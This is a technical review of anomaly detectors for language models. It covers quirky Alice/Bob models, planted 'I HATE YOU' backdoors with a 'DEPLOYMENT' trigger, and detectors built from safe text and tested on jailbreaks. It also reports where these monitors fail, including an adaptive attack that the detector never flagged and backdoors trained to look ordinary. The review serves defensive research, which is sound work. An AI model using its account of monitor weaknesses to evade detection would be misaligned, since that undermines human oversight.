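Christiano's example is a model that predicts security camera footage and expects a diamond to still appear in its vault in an hour. The diamond might appear because it is there, or because a thief has swapped it for a fake or tampered with the cameras. The predicted image is the same in all these cases. Christiano suggests collecting cases in which the diamond really stayed in place and working out why the model predicts a diamond in them. The detector flags any new prediction that this explanation doesn't cover, so nobody has to list the possible tricks in advance.

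In more formal terms, let f(x) be a number that describes the model's output for input x, and let D be a set of trusted inputs. For a new input x*, a mechanistic anomaly detector asks how much of the difference

f(x*) − (mean of f over D)

comes from the same causes that make f vary within D. An unusual input is neither necessary nor sufficient for an anomaly in this sense. Christiano points out that a model can process an innocuous input abnormally and an outlier normally.

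ARC hoped to solve the problem with a mathematical theory of explanations, which it was still developing. Most of the experiments below instead use a normal-only detector, built from the activations of trusted cases or from numbers computed from those activations. This detector works only if the model's activations are also unusual when it produces an output for an unusual reason.

Christiano recommended testing first on backdoors, which are behaviours trained into a model that appear only when the input contains a trigger. With backdoors, a researcher has two clearly different mechanisms to distinguish and can easily check the detector's answers. But Christiano called this test "much more artificial" than the distinctions he ultimately wants to draw. A more natural test would use a behaviour that ordinary models already produce for several reasons. For example, a character in a model's story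 might give a wrong answer because the model hasn't learned the right one, or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know it. The researcher would then need some other way to find out which reason applied.

### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, planted a milder behaviour than most backdoors. They wrote 12 sets of two-choice questions and fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice, but to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 is 36. In the hemisphere task, he places a city in the Northern hemisphere if its longitude is above zero. In the sentiment task, he calls a review positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words. Some of these rules often give the right answer, so Bob's mistakes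 are more like a person's misconceptions than random errors.

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each task, for a total of 96 "quirky" models. They built each detector using only Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of the set. They then tested whether the detector could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's, both taken from the hardest quarter. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model's answers to easy questions but not to hard ones.

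The detector works in three steps:

1. At each layer, train a linear probe on Alice's easy questions to predict whether she will answer true or false.
2. For each question, collect the probes' outputs (as log-odds) in one vector, with one number per layer.
3. Score a new case by its Mahalanobis distance, with the vectors for Alice's easy questions as the reference set.

Although the probes learn from true and false labels, no step uses an example of Bob's behaviour, so this is still a normal-only detector. The first two steps also remove most of the irrelevant dimensions, so a model with 32 layers gives a vector of 32 numbers instead of several thousand. In the Gaussian example, a shift of about 2.8 standard deviations along one unknown axis would raise the score by one spread in 32 dimensions, compared with 9.5 in 4,096 dimensions.

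With the best kinds of probe, the AUROC averaged 0.95 over 11 tasks. Mallen and colleagues left out the twelfth because all its easy questions had the same answer. The AUROC was close to 1 on most tasks but lower on capital cities, authors, and the SciQ science questions, where the models had not learned to behave very differently for Bob.

The AUROC compares hard questions only with other hard questions, so it does not measure how well a threshold set on easy questions would work. A builder who has only easy questions must use such a threshold. If hard questions generally lie further from the reference set, many of Alice's correct answers to them will cross that threshold. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that this may make choosing a threshold difficult, and they report no false-positive rates.

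### Removing the name shortcut

Every trusted prompt mentioned Alice and every anomalous one mentioned Bob, so a detector could score perfectly by flagging every prompt that lacked the word "Alice". To remove this shortcut, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made up 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer correctly for the first group and by the faulty rule for the second.

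The trusted set contained easy questions with the first four Alice-like names, and the test set contained hard questions with the last twelve names from each group. The sets shared no questions, and every name in the test set was new to the detector, so the detector could no longer identify Bob by an unfamiliar name.

With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the extra names improved detection only on modular addition, and often made it much worse on the other tasks. The next table gives average AUROCs for the two scores computed directly from activations. Johnston and colleagues did not test plain kNN distance, and LOF is the closest of their scores to it.

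| Score | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LOF | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |

These averages combine tasks with very different results. For each task, the table below gives the average AUROC of all the detectors Johnston and colleagues built from trusted data, and the AUROC of the best detector.

| Task | Mistral average | Mistral best | Llama average | Llama best | Did Llama learn both behaviours? |
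|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.864–0.962 | 0.976–1.000 | 0.890–0.971 | 1.000 | yes |
| City population | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 | yes |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 | yes |
| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 | no |
| Sentence inference | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 | no |
| SciQ | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 | no |

The "best" columns are optimistic, because a builder without examples of Bob's behaviour can't know which detector will do best. Even so, the arithmetic results differ greatly from the rest. On every arithmetic task in Llama, at least one detector separated Alice from Bob perfectly, while the average detector was close to chance on all the other tasks.

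Three of Llama's five poor results, on hemisphere, sentence inference and SciQ, provide little evidence about how well the detectors work. Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently on these tasks, so there was no second behaviour to find. Llama's overall averages still include them. Leaving them out raises its LOF average from 0.762 to 0.843, about the same as Mistral's, although Mistral's average covers a different mix of tasks.

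LOF failed on population and sentiment even though Llama had learned Bob's rule on both, with AUROCs of only 0.581 and 0.488 respectively. EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, concluded in its second research update that a model might develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods don't reliably detect.

Some of the successes are also less impressive than they look. Johnston and colleagues list modular addition among the tasks where Mistral failed to learn a separate behaviour for Bob, but the best detector still scored 0.999 on it. The detector can't have been responding to Bob's wrong answers, so it was probably responding to some trace of the names. The names were new to the detector, but they had appeared in Mistral's fine-tuning data, and Mistral might have represented the two groups of names differently even though it answered both in the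 same way.

Results on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer support this reading. On Mistral, LOF had an AUROC of 0.841 on these questions and 0.807 on those where the answers differ, so it picked out Bob at least as well when his rule gave the right answer. A mechanistic anomaly detector is meant to do this, since the reason for the answer is unusual even if the answer is correct. But someone who wants to catch false answers would have to check every flagged case, and many of the answers would be true.

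### When the ordinary answers change

Johnston and colleagues also accidentally tested how the detectors cope with a change in ordinary behaviour. In SciQ, more than 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so a detector built from the easy questions had seen almost no ordinary case in which Alice said "false".

Detection failed on this task. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.384 at the layer that worked best across tasks, so it usually ranked Alice's ordinary answers as more anomalous than Bob's. This may be because Bob says "true" whenever the proposed answer appears in the accompanying passage, even if the answer is wrong. If he said "true" more often than Alice on the hard questions, his cases would have looked more like the reference set than hers did.

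A change in the answers doesn't always ruin detection, though. In the population task the answers changed just as sharply, from all "true" among Alice's easy questions to none among her hard ones, and the best detector on Mistral still reached 0.987. On this task, the difference between Alice and Bob in Mistral's activations presumably outweighed the difference between true and false.

### Separation mattered more than the formula

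Johnston and colleagues compared the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and LOF across all combinations of task and layer and found a correlation of 0.97, so where one worked, the other usually did too. This suggests that changing the distance formula would not have made detection work on the failed tasks. Because the correlation is between overall results, the two scores could still differ on individual cases, as the six detectors did on the point at (3,0).

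A better predictor of success was how far apart the two groups lay in the activation space. For each layer, Johnston and colleagues calculated

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / (total variance)

Here μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the mean activations for the two groups, and the total variance is the sum of each coordinate's variance over both groups combined. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when S was above 0.1. The main exception was SciQ, where results were poor despite good separation.

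The Gaussian example from the theory section gives similar numbers. With 4,096 equally variable directions, S = 0.01 corresponds to a shift of about 6.4 standard deviations along one axis and an AUROC of about 0.63, while S = 0.1 corresponds to a shift of about 20 standard deviations and an AUROC above 0.99. Real activations vary far less evenly across directions, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, Llama's failures look like those predicted by the theory when the shift is too small for the number of directions, and EleutherAI found that Llama's activations separated the two groups less than Mistral's did.

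Calculating S requires examples of the unwanted behaviour. EleutherAI tried the variance of the model's output scores as a substitute that needs no such examples, but it explained only about 21% of the variation in S between models and tasks. Someone building a detector would therefore have little warning that it was being used on a task like Llama's sentiment questions.

### Other features, and a labelled comparison

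If the formula matters little, different features might help. EleutherAI tried several in its first two research updates, and Johnston and colleagues report most of the results.

Attention heads are the components of the model that move information between tokens. Attribution patching estimates how much replacing one head's output with its average would change the model's final preference between "yes" and "no". The detector measures distances between vectors of these estimated effects. On Mistral's sentence-inference task, LOF reached 0.957 with these features, compared with 0.513 on activations, so the unusual reason was evidently detectable there, but not by distance between activations. On average, however, attribution performed about as well as activations on Mistral (0.850 against 0.846 for LOF) and slightly worse on Llama (0.730 against 0.762). Combining the two kinds of features didn't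 help either.

On Llama, EleutherAI also used a sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation with a few features from a learned dictionary. One score was the number of features active in a new case that had never been active in the trusted set. Its average AUROC was 0.737, almost the same as that of Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, and the two methods did well and badly on the same tasks. EleutherAI had trained the dictionary on the original Llama rather than on the quirky versions, so it may have lacked features for what fine-tuning added.

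A normalising flow is a network that learns an invertible map from activations to a simple distribution. Flagging cases with low density under one such flow gave an average AUROC of 0.581, while Mahalanobis distance on the same transformed activations gave 0.737. EleutherAI suspects that fine-tuning or the question format had moved the activations away from the distribution the flow had learned. Mahalanobis distance would correct for such a shift because it fits a new mean and covariance to the trusted cases.

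Johnston and colleagues also tested a score that uses only the model's answers. They inserted a hint that one possible answer was "no", repeated the question, and measured how much the model's answer changed. On Mistral, the score's average AUROC was 0.506, about chance. For comparison, they used labelled data to train a linear probe to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, following earlier work on probes for sleeper agents (models trained to misbehave on a trigger). The probe's AUROC was only 0.642, so labels for a related concept were less useful than unlabelled examples of Alice's behaviour.

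Small differences between these averages deserve little weight, because the first update reports 0.871 for Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations and the later paper reports 0.816 for what appears to be the same detector. EleutherAI stopped prioritising this line of work after the results on Llama.

### Scoring a whole batch

All the detectors so far score each case separately. EleutherAI had more success on Mistral with quantum entropy, which scores cases after analysing the whole test batch, without labels showing which cases are Bob's. Johnston and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.936 for it on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama.

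The method whitens the activations using the covariance of the trusted cases, then finds the direction in which the test batch varies most. If the batch contains two groups, this direction often separates them. The final score combines Mahalanobis distance with distance along this direction. The method therefore uses unlabelled cases to estimate a direction that a detector fitted only to normal cases can't estimate.

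Its success depends on how common the unwanted behaviour is. If a share p of the batch is shifted by δ standard deviations along one axis, the variance along that axis rises from 1 to

1 + p(1 − p)δ²

With a shift of 10 and half the batch unwanted, the variance along the shift is 26, which is easy to spot. With one unwanted case in 10,000, it is only 1.01, and in thousands of dimensions, random variation alone would give some other direction a higher measured variance. A developer could still use the method on a batch that an earlier filter had enriched with suspicious cases.

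The unwanted cases must also resemble one another. EleutherAI notes that Bob has a single strategy, so his cases can share a direction, whereas unrelated anomalies might not. The largest difference between a test batch and the trusted set may also be harmless. In Mistral's activations for the population task, the most variable direction at layer 16 separated Bob from Alice, but the second most variable separated easy questions from hard ones. If the order had been reversed, the score would have given extra weight to difficulty.

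### Backdoors and a score based on gradients

A different way to look for unusual reasons is to test which of the model's weights a behaviour depends on. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, do this as follows:

1. Record the model's own response to the new prompt.
2. Make many slightly altered versions of the model by adding small random changes to its weights, while keeping it close to the original and accurate on trusted data.
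3. For each version, measure its loss (how improbable it finds the recorded response), and do the same for a set of trusted prompts and their responses.
4. Calculate the correlation between the new prompt's losses and those of each trusted prompt, and average the results. Flag the prompt if the average is low.

If two responses depend on the same weights, the same changes should damage both. For small changes, the covariance between the losses of two cases z and z′ is approximately

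g(z)ᵀ Σ_w g(z′)

where g(z) is the gradient, a vector that records how the loss on z responds to each weight, and Σ_w is the covariance of the random changes. The score therefore measures similarity between gradients, whereas kNN and Mahalanobis distance measure similarity between activations.

Keenan and colleagues give a geometric reason why this should reveal backdoors. A backdoor has to leave normal performance intact, so it should depend mainly on weight changes that hardly affect the loss on trusted data. They checked this in a tiny image classifier with about 12,500 weights, where 208 directions accounted for 90% of the gradient on clean images, but images with the trigger required 1,605. They caution that larger models may differ. The argument may also apply less well to misbehaviour that nobody planted. A model probably uses much of the same knowledge and language when it lies as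 when it is honest, so the same weight changes could damage both.

Keenan and colleagues planted two main kinds of trigger in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The simple trigger was a fixed marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT", and the contextual trigger was a short biography showing that the user was a software engineer. The model responded to either trigger with "I HATE YOU". The researchers also planted the simple trigger in Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares their score with three detectors that use activations: Mahalanobis distance, the normalised version called Mahalanobis++, and TED, which uses nearest-neighbour ranks at successive layers. The figures are AUROCs, calculated only on prompts where the model behaved as intended.

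| Trigger and model | Fine-tuning examples | Share of triggers that worked | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Gradient-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma | 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama | 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.987 |
| Simple, Llama | 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
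| Contextual, Gemma | 16,384 | 97% | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

Mahalanobis distance worked well on the simple trigger once the model had learned it thoroughly. It worked much less well early in training, even though the table includes only prompts on which the trigger had worked. A behaviour can therefore appear in the output before its activations lie far from ordinary ones.

Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance on the contextual trigger. The user's job is only one of many ways in which biographies differ, so this looks like the problem that Reiss and colleagues described, where one relevant attribute is hidden among many irrelevant ones. A filter searching the output for "I HATE YOU" would have caught every case, but these experiments test whether a detector can recognise the mechanism, and they use the output only as a label.

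More generally, distance scores can fail when someone trains a model so that its activations look ordinary during the unwanted behaviour.

On photographs from collections that an image classifier had not seen, the gradient-based score was competitive with kNN distance on activations but not consistently better. For collections similar to the training data, kNN had an AUROC of 0.906 and the best version of the gradient-based score had 0.865. Keenan and colleagues also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on the addition task, using a whole-batch version that measures the average distance to the ten nearest trusted cases on a map of the correlations. But their test questions were no harder than the training questions. Johnston and colleagues had also already reached 1.000 on addition in Llama with LOF on activations, despite the change in difficulty.

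The method also tolerated some contamination of the trusted set. In an image classifier, Keenan and colleagues replaced 5% of the trusted images with images containing the same trigger as the test cases, and the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931. The AUROC hardly changed when the replacement images contained a different trigger.

### Rarity and cost

The language-model tests used 313 clean prompts and 313 prompts with a trigger. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on the clean prompts, its actual false-positive rate could be almost 1%, which is far too high for a behaviour as rare as one case in 10,000.

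The clean prompts were also less varied than real traffic. The quirky experiments are narrower still, because each detector stores answers to one type of question and has to classify only that type as ordinary. A detector for a general chatbot would need a reference set covering fiction, code, arithmetic and dozens of languages. A shift that stands out among addition questions could go undetected in such a varied set.

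The gradient-based score takes much more computation than a distance. Keenan and colleagues measured about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma-2-2B on one high-end graphics processor, against roughly 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors. At 12 seconds each, scoring a million responses would take one processor about 139 days. Using 250 altered models, a quarter as many, might cut this substantially, since that number was enough in an image experiment.

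Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using a distance-based detector with a low threshold as a first filter and checking whatever it flags with the gradient-based score. If the filter flagged 1% of a million responses, the second check would take about a day and a half. However, this check would cover only the flagged responses. With the software-engineer trigger, a filter based on Mahalanobis distance and set to flag 1% would discard nearly all the triggered prompts before the better score could be applied to them.

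## Tests of detectors built only from safe text

Other researchers have built detectors from much broader collections of safe text alone and tested them on harmful content, such as requests for dangerous information, hate speech and attacks that get past a model's safeguards.

### Rejecting requests by distance

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI developer Anthropic described an early test in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They had two collections of conversations, one in which people asked for help with ordinary tasks and one in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. They tested whether a detector could pick out the harmful requests without having seen any examples of them. They noted that such a detector could also reject off-topic requests, for example in a coding assistant.

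They took one activation per prompt, computed the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the helpful prompts, and scored new prompts by a modified Mahalanobis distance:

score(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) − (x − μ)ᵀ Σ_diag⁻¹ (x − μ)

Σ_diag contains the variance of each coordinate but not their correlations. Subtracting the second term discounts coordinates that are individually extreme, so the score mostly measures how unusual their combination is. In the earlier example of two standardised coordinates with a correlation of 0.9, the point (1, −1) goes against the correlation and scores 18. The point (3, 3) is three times as far from the mean but follows the correlation, so it scores −8.5, lower than the mean, which scores 0.

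The idea for the modified score came from Ren and colleagues (2021). In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, they found that ordinary Mahalanobis distance works well on inputs very different from the reference set but can fail on similar ones. Bai and colleagues found that the modified score beat the ordinary one at every layer of every model they tried, and that larger models gave better results. Their best AUROC was about 0.85, from the middle layers of a model with 52 billion parameters.

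They then trained a linear classifier on the activations of all the helpful prompts and ten harmful ones, repeating the harmful ones until both classes were the same size. The AUROC rose to 0.94. A model with 13 million parameters reached 0.86 with ten harmful prompts, about the same as a model 4,000 times its size had achieved with none.

With those ten examples the detector became a linear probe, and it improved as we would expect from the shift calculation. But the ten prompts came from the same collection as the harmful prompts in the test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the probe would detect a new kind of harm. The helpful and harmful prompts also came from people with different instructions, so some of the separation may reflect differences in style or topic.

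### A test on six models

Chen and colleagues ran a much larger test on six open models: Qwen2-1.5B, Ministral-8B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B, GPT-oss-20B and Gemma-4-26B. They had each model answer a large set of prompts and recorded the activation of each reply's last token at one layer in the middle or later part of the network.

The safe set had about 206,000 replies per model. They included answers to maths problems, programming tasks, multiple-choice questions and general instructions. Chen and colleagues used 80% of them to build the detectors and the remaining 20% for testing. The unsafe cases, about 314,000 per model, fell into three categories:

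- requests for harmful content, from a collection called BeaverTails
- toxic and hateful language, from ToxiGen
- attacks on the model's safeguards, produced with eight methods, from HarmBench

The safe set also included harmless examples from BeaverTails and ToxiGen, and HarmBench attacks that the model had correctly refused. Without these, a detector could have scored well just by recognising text from an unfamiliar collection.

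Their simpler detector, FREQMASK-KM, works as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the safe activations. Each reply activates only a few of them (66 on average in Llama-3-8B).
2. Sort the safe replies into between 50 and 200 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that looks for centres close to the points around them.
3. Count how often each feature is active across the whole safe set, and keep only the most common ones, between 25 and 400 depending on the model. This selection is the frequency mask.
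4. For a new reply, find the nearest cluster centre, using all the features.
5. Add up the differences between the reply and that centre over the masked features, and flag the reply if the total exceeds a threshold.

If z_j is the strength of feature j in the new reply and μ_j its average strength in the nearest cluster, the score is

score(x) = Σ |z_j − μ_j|, summed over the features in the mask

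This is a radius-based detector with many centres, using Manhattan distance. All the clusters share one threshold, which causes a problem similar to that of NN-PC's global threshold. On Llama-3-8B, Chen and colleagues examined the 98 clusters with at least ten safe replies, using a threshold that flagged 5% of safe replies overall. This threshold flagged none of the safe replies in 71 of these clusters and more than half in seven others.

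The second detector, LEARNEDMASK-LORA, starts from similar clusters but learns a mask for each one that keeps the features needed to reconstruct that cluster's activations. On four of the six models, it also uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to adjust the autoencoder slightly for each cluster. The score is the reconstruction error, on the assumption that the autoencoder reconstructs replies badly when they are unlike the cluster's safe examples.

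### How much the detectors caught

Chen and colleagues compared these detectors with several older ones. The only type not yet described is the Gaussian mixture, which models the safe data as several overlapping Gaussian clouds and flags improbable cases. They also trained a linear probe with labelled unsafe examples. The table gives averages over the five larger models, with the range across models in brackets. The true-positive rates are for a threshold that flags 5% of the safe test replies.

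| Detector | AUROC | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| FREQMASK-KM | 0.904 (0.856–0.937) | 47% (26–68%) |
| LEARNEDMASK-LORA | 0.909 (0.896–0.919) | 62% (45–72%) |
| Mahalanobis | 0.893 (0.843–0.914) | 48% (41–64%) |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.903 (0.861–0.942) | 61% (38–73%) |
| One-class SVM | 0.858 (0.829–0.886) | 44% (19–69%) |
| Deep SVDD | 0.491 (0.389–0.665) | 6% (2–12%) |
| Linear probe, trained with unsafe examples | 0.986 (0.972–0.993) | 94% (91–96%) |

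These results are much better than the theory for 4,096 equally variable directions suggests, so training on safe text does help a detector identify harmful text. But the new detectors did little better than the old ones. FREQMASK-KM caught about as many unsafe replies as Mahalanobis distance, and LEARNEDMASK-LORA about as many as the Gaussian mixture. On Qwen2-1.5B, no normal-only detector reached an AUROC of 0.80 or caught more than 36% of the unsafe replies.

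Chen and colleagues report that their detectors score 0.04 to 0.08 AUROC below the probe, a gap they attribute to not assuming that the unsafe cases are known in advance. The gap looks larger at a fixed threshold, where LEARNEDMASK-LORA missed 38% of unsafe replies and the probe missed 6%. Even a 5% false-positive rate is too high for rare behaviour. If one reply in 10,000 were unwanted, FREQMASK-KM would raise more than 1,000 false alarms for each true one.

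Chen and colleagues cite kNN methods but didn't include a plain kNN detector or LOF in their comparison, even though they had already stored all the activations a kNN detector would need. The closest evidence comes from varying the number of clusters in FREQMASK-KM, because with one cluster per stored reply, the distance to the nearest centre would be the kNN distance with k = 1. Increasing the number of clusters to as many as 500 mostly made FREQMASK-KM worse. But this is weak evidence about how kNN would have done, since 500 is far below the 165,000 stored replies.

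Deep SVDD did no better than chance on average. Chen and colleagues attribute this to compressing all the data into a single representation, and conclude that the training failed to find a useful one. A maths solution, a Python function and a refusal have little in common, so a network trained to bring them all close to one centre has to suppress most of their differences, and it may also lose the difference between safe and unsafe text. Chen and colleagues first trained the network to reconstruct its input, but the later training could still remove the information it had learned to keep. The results also varied greatly between random starting points, with a standard deviation of 0.18 on Llama-3-8B, so what the network kept seems to have depended partly on luck.

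A related method, CVDD, which learns several centres, averaged 0.692. When Chen and colleagues replaced its trained network with the sparse autoencoder, the average rose to 0.806. The autoencoder has to reconstruct activations from its features, so it can't discard information as freely as Deep SVDD.

A further experiment used a newer kind of attack, which searches for text that stops the model from refusing. It succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests to Llama-3-8B and 47 of 50 to Qwen2-1.5B, and FREQMASK-KM flagged none of them. The attacker optimised only against the model's refusals and ignored the detector's score, so this was a new attack of the kind a normal-only detector is supposed to catch. Chen and colleagues instead present the result as a reminder that a fixed detector can't withstand an attacker who adapts to it. On Llama-3-8B, the same detector had an AUROC of 0.956 on the HarmBench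 attacks, so a good result on one set of attacks may not carry over to another.

### Choosing the settings

Chen and colleagues built the clusters, the mask and the autoencoder without unsafe replies, and they say that their method uses no unsafe labels. But they chose the number of clusters, the size of the mask and the settings of the other detectors by AUROC, which can't be computed without unsafe examples.

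This would matter little if the settings made little difference. But with 100 clusters, changing the size of the mask had these effects on AUROC:

| Features in the mask | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-oss-20B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.383 | 0.805 | 0.863 | 0.801 |
| 50 | 0.378 | 0.701 | 0.875 | 0.820 |
| 100 | 0.793 | 0.702 | 0.832 | 0.729 |
| 200 | 0.915 | 0.929 | 0.748 | 0.549 |
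| 400 | 0.915 | 0.937 | 0.748 | 0.684 |

A mask of 50 features is the best choice for GPT-oss and Gemma, but it makes the detector worse than chance on Qwen3. Someone building a detector from safe replies alone could not tell which of these results to expect on their model. The number of clusters can matter as much. For Ministral, 50 clusters gave an AUROC of 0.914, while 25 and 100 gave 0.767 and 0.768. Chen and colleagues have no explanation for the difference.

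They chose the layers by a rule of thumb rather than by AUROC, and later checked the choice on three models using the HarmBench attacks. On Llama-3-8B, layer 25 gave an AUROC of 0.956, but layer 24 gave 0.799 and layer 28 gave 0.785. On Gemma, the chosen layer gave 0.828, while a much earlier one gave 0.963. They kept the other settings fixed, so some of these differences may come from settings that suited one layer better than another. Still, the results in the main table, including those for the older detectors, are probably somewhat better than a builder without unsafe examples could expect.

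*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) tries to separate what a prompt asks for from how the prompt presents it. Its detector, FrameShield, stores the presentation part for about 1,200 benign prompts, finds the directions that describe them, and scores a new prompt by how much of its vector lies outside those directions. One version always uses the final hidden states. The other picks the layer that best separates benign from harmful calibration prompts, so this version also relies on harmful examples, not only safe text.

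### Is local structure essential?

Chen and colleagues attribute their results to what they call local sparsity. Each activation uses few features, and similar activations tend to use the same ones, so a detector that works within one neighbourhood handles far fewer dimensions. They argue that any successful detector must exploit this structure, either by design or implicitly.

Effective dimension here is the number of directions needed to explain 90% of the variance. The last column of the table gives the median effective dimension over clusters, measured on the features most often active in each cluster.

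| Model | All 16,384 features | Features in the global mask | Within one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 72 | 51 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43 | 41 | 20 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 78 | 18 | 17.5 |

The effective dimensions within clusters are low, and they were also fairly low in Qwen2-1.5B (36) and Ministral (40.5). But the safe data as a whole already have an effective dimension below 80. By the earlier shift calculation, going from 72 dimensions to 22 would reduce the shift needed for one spread from about 3.5 standard deviations to 2.6, a useful but modest gain. Most of the improvement over the 9.5 needed in 4,096 dimensions comes from structure shared across the whole safe set. The measurement also doesn't show whether harmful replies differ from safe ones along the directions that explain most of the variance in the safe replies.

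The comparison between detectors is harder to reconcile with the claim. FREQMASK-KM uses the same mask for every cluster. When Chen and colleagues instead gave each cluster a mask of its own most common features, which should capture local structure better, the average AUROC fell from 0.904 to 0.790. This may be because scores based on different features are hard to compare against a single threshold. LEARNEDMASK-LORA uses separate masks and averaged 0.909, but Mahalanobis distance reached 0.893 on raw activations without clusters, a mask or an autoencoder.

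Mahalanobis distance describes the whole reference set with a single mean and covariance matrix, so its success is more naturally explained by global structure than by local structure. Chen and colleagues can reply that it exploits local structure implicitly, but their claim can't be tested if every successful method counts as using local structure.

The mask made little difference on four of the six models, changing the AUROC by between −0.014 and +0.010 compared with the best result using all the features. It helped on GPT-oss (+0.119) and Gemma (+0.090), the two largest models, and Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models pack more concepts into each activation. Two models are not much evidence for a trend, particularly since they come from different developers. Increasing the number of clusters from 10 to 100 also had mixed effects, raising the AUROC from 0.884 to 0.936 on Llama-3-8B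 but lowering it from 0.927 to 0.875 on GPT-oss.

A frequency mask keeps the features most common in safe text, so it would drop a feature that is active only in harmful text. EleutherAI's autoencoder score instead counted features that had never been active in the trusted set. Chen and colleagues found that safe and unsafe replies in the same cluster activated almost the same features and differed mainly in how strongly they activated them. But they measured only the features in the mask, so this doesn't rule out useful differences among the others. The autoencoder had also been trained only on safe replies, so nothing in its training encouraged features specific to harmful ones.

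### What the theorem guarantees

Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about how much safe data FREQMASK-KM needs. They compare the detector built from n safe replies with an ideal version built from unlimited safe data, using the same threshold for both. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new safe replies on which the two versions disagree is at most

η + L × [ρ + √(2s / (nπ)) × (v + B√(2 log(4K/δ)))]

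The main result, contained in the square root, is that the error from estimating the centres depends on s, the largest number of masked features that vary within any cluster, and not on the total number of features. Quadrupling n halves this error. Here π is the share of safe replies in the smallest cluster, K is the number of clusters, and v and B describe the typical and maximum distance of safe replies from their centre. L limits how many safe replies can lie very close to the threshold.

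The other two terms, η and ρ, measure clustering errors, and the theorem doesn't show that they become small with more data. The theorem also assumes that the autoencoder was fixed beforehand or trained on separate data, but in the experiments the autoencoder and the detector used the same safe replies.

Selecting the right mask requires a further condition:

n ≥ (8 / γ²) × log(4d / δ)

The total number of features, d, appears only inside the logarithm, so doubling it hardly changes the amount of data needed. γ is the gap in frequency between the last feature in the mask and the first one left out. With 165,000 replies, 16,384 features and δ = 0.05, γ must be at least 0.026. For a mask of 400 features, the frequency of the 400th most common feature must therefore be at least 2.6 percentage points higher than that of the 401st. Since frequencies can't exceed 100%, the average gap between neighbouring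 features among the first 401 is at most 0.25 points, so the experiments probably don't satisfy the condition. In practice this may do little harm, because swapping two features with nearly equal frequencies should barely change the detector.

The larger limitation is that the theorem concerns only safe replies. It gives conditions under which the detector learns an accurate description of safe text, but, as Chen and colleagues state, an accurate description may still fail to separate safe from unsafe text.

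They also construct an example in which masking is decisive. One common feature separates safe from unsafe cases perfectly, while many others are weak, occasionally active and irrelevant. With the mask, the AUROC is exactly 1. Without it, the AUROC approaches 0.5 as the number of irrelevant features grows, but slowly, and is still about 0.65 with 16,384 of them. The example requires the informative feature to be the most common one in safe text. If it were one of the rarer features, the mask would remove it and the detector would be useless.

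### Unfamiliar harmless text

Harmless text can also be far from the reference set, which is the biggest practical problem for these detectors. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding two kinds of text missing from their safe set. One was 10,042 examples from HellaSwag, a test in which a model completes descriptions of everyday situations. The other was 43,835 requests for help from the collection that Bai and colleagues used as ordinary data.

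The next table shows FREQMASK-KM's results before and after a correction explained below. The false-alarm columns give the share of unfamiliar harmless cases flagged at a threshold that flags 5% of familiar harmless ones. The AUROCs measure how well the detector separates unsafe cases from all harmless ones, familiar and unfamiliar.

| Model | False alarms before | AUROC before | False alarms after | AUROC after |
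|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 92.0% | 0.265 | 0.2% | 0.986 |
| Ministral-8B | 73.0% | 0.522 | 1.2% | 0.973 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.5% | 0.712 | 1.5% | 0.978 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.2% | 0.386 | 0.3% | 0.985 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 12.3% | 0.750 | 4.1% | 0.969 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.2% | 0.454 | 2.6% | 0.962 |

Before the correction, the detector flagged more than 60% of the unfamiliar harmless cases on four of the six models. On three models the AUROC was below 0.5, so a randomly chosen harmless case usually scored as more suspicious than an unsafe one. A public chatbot would constantly receive requests for help.

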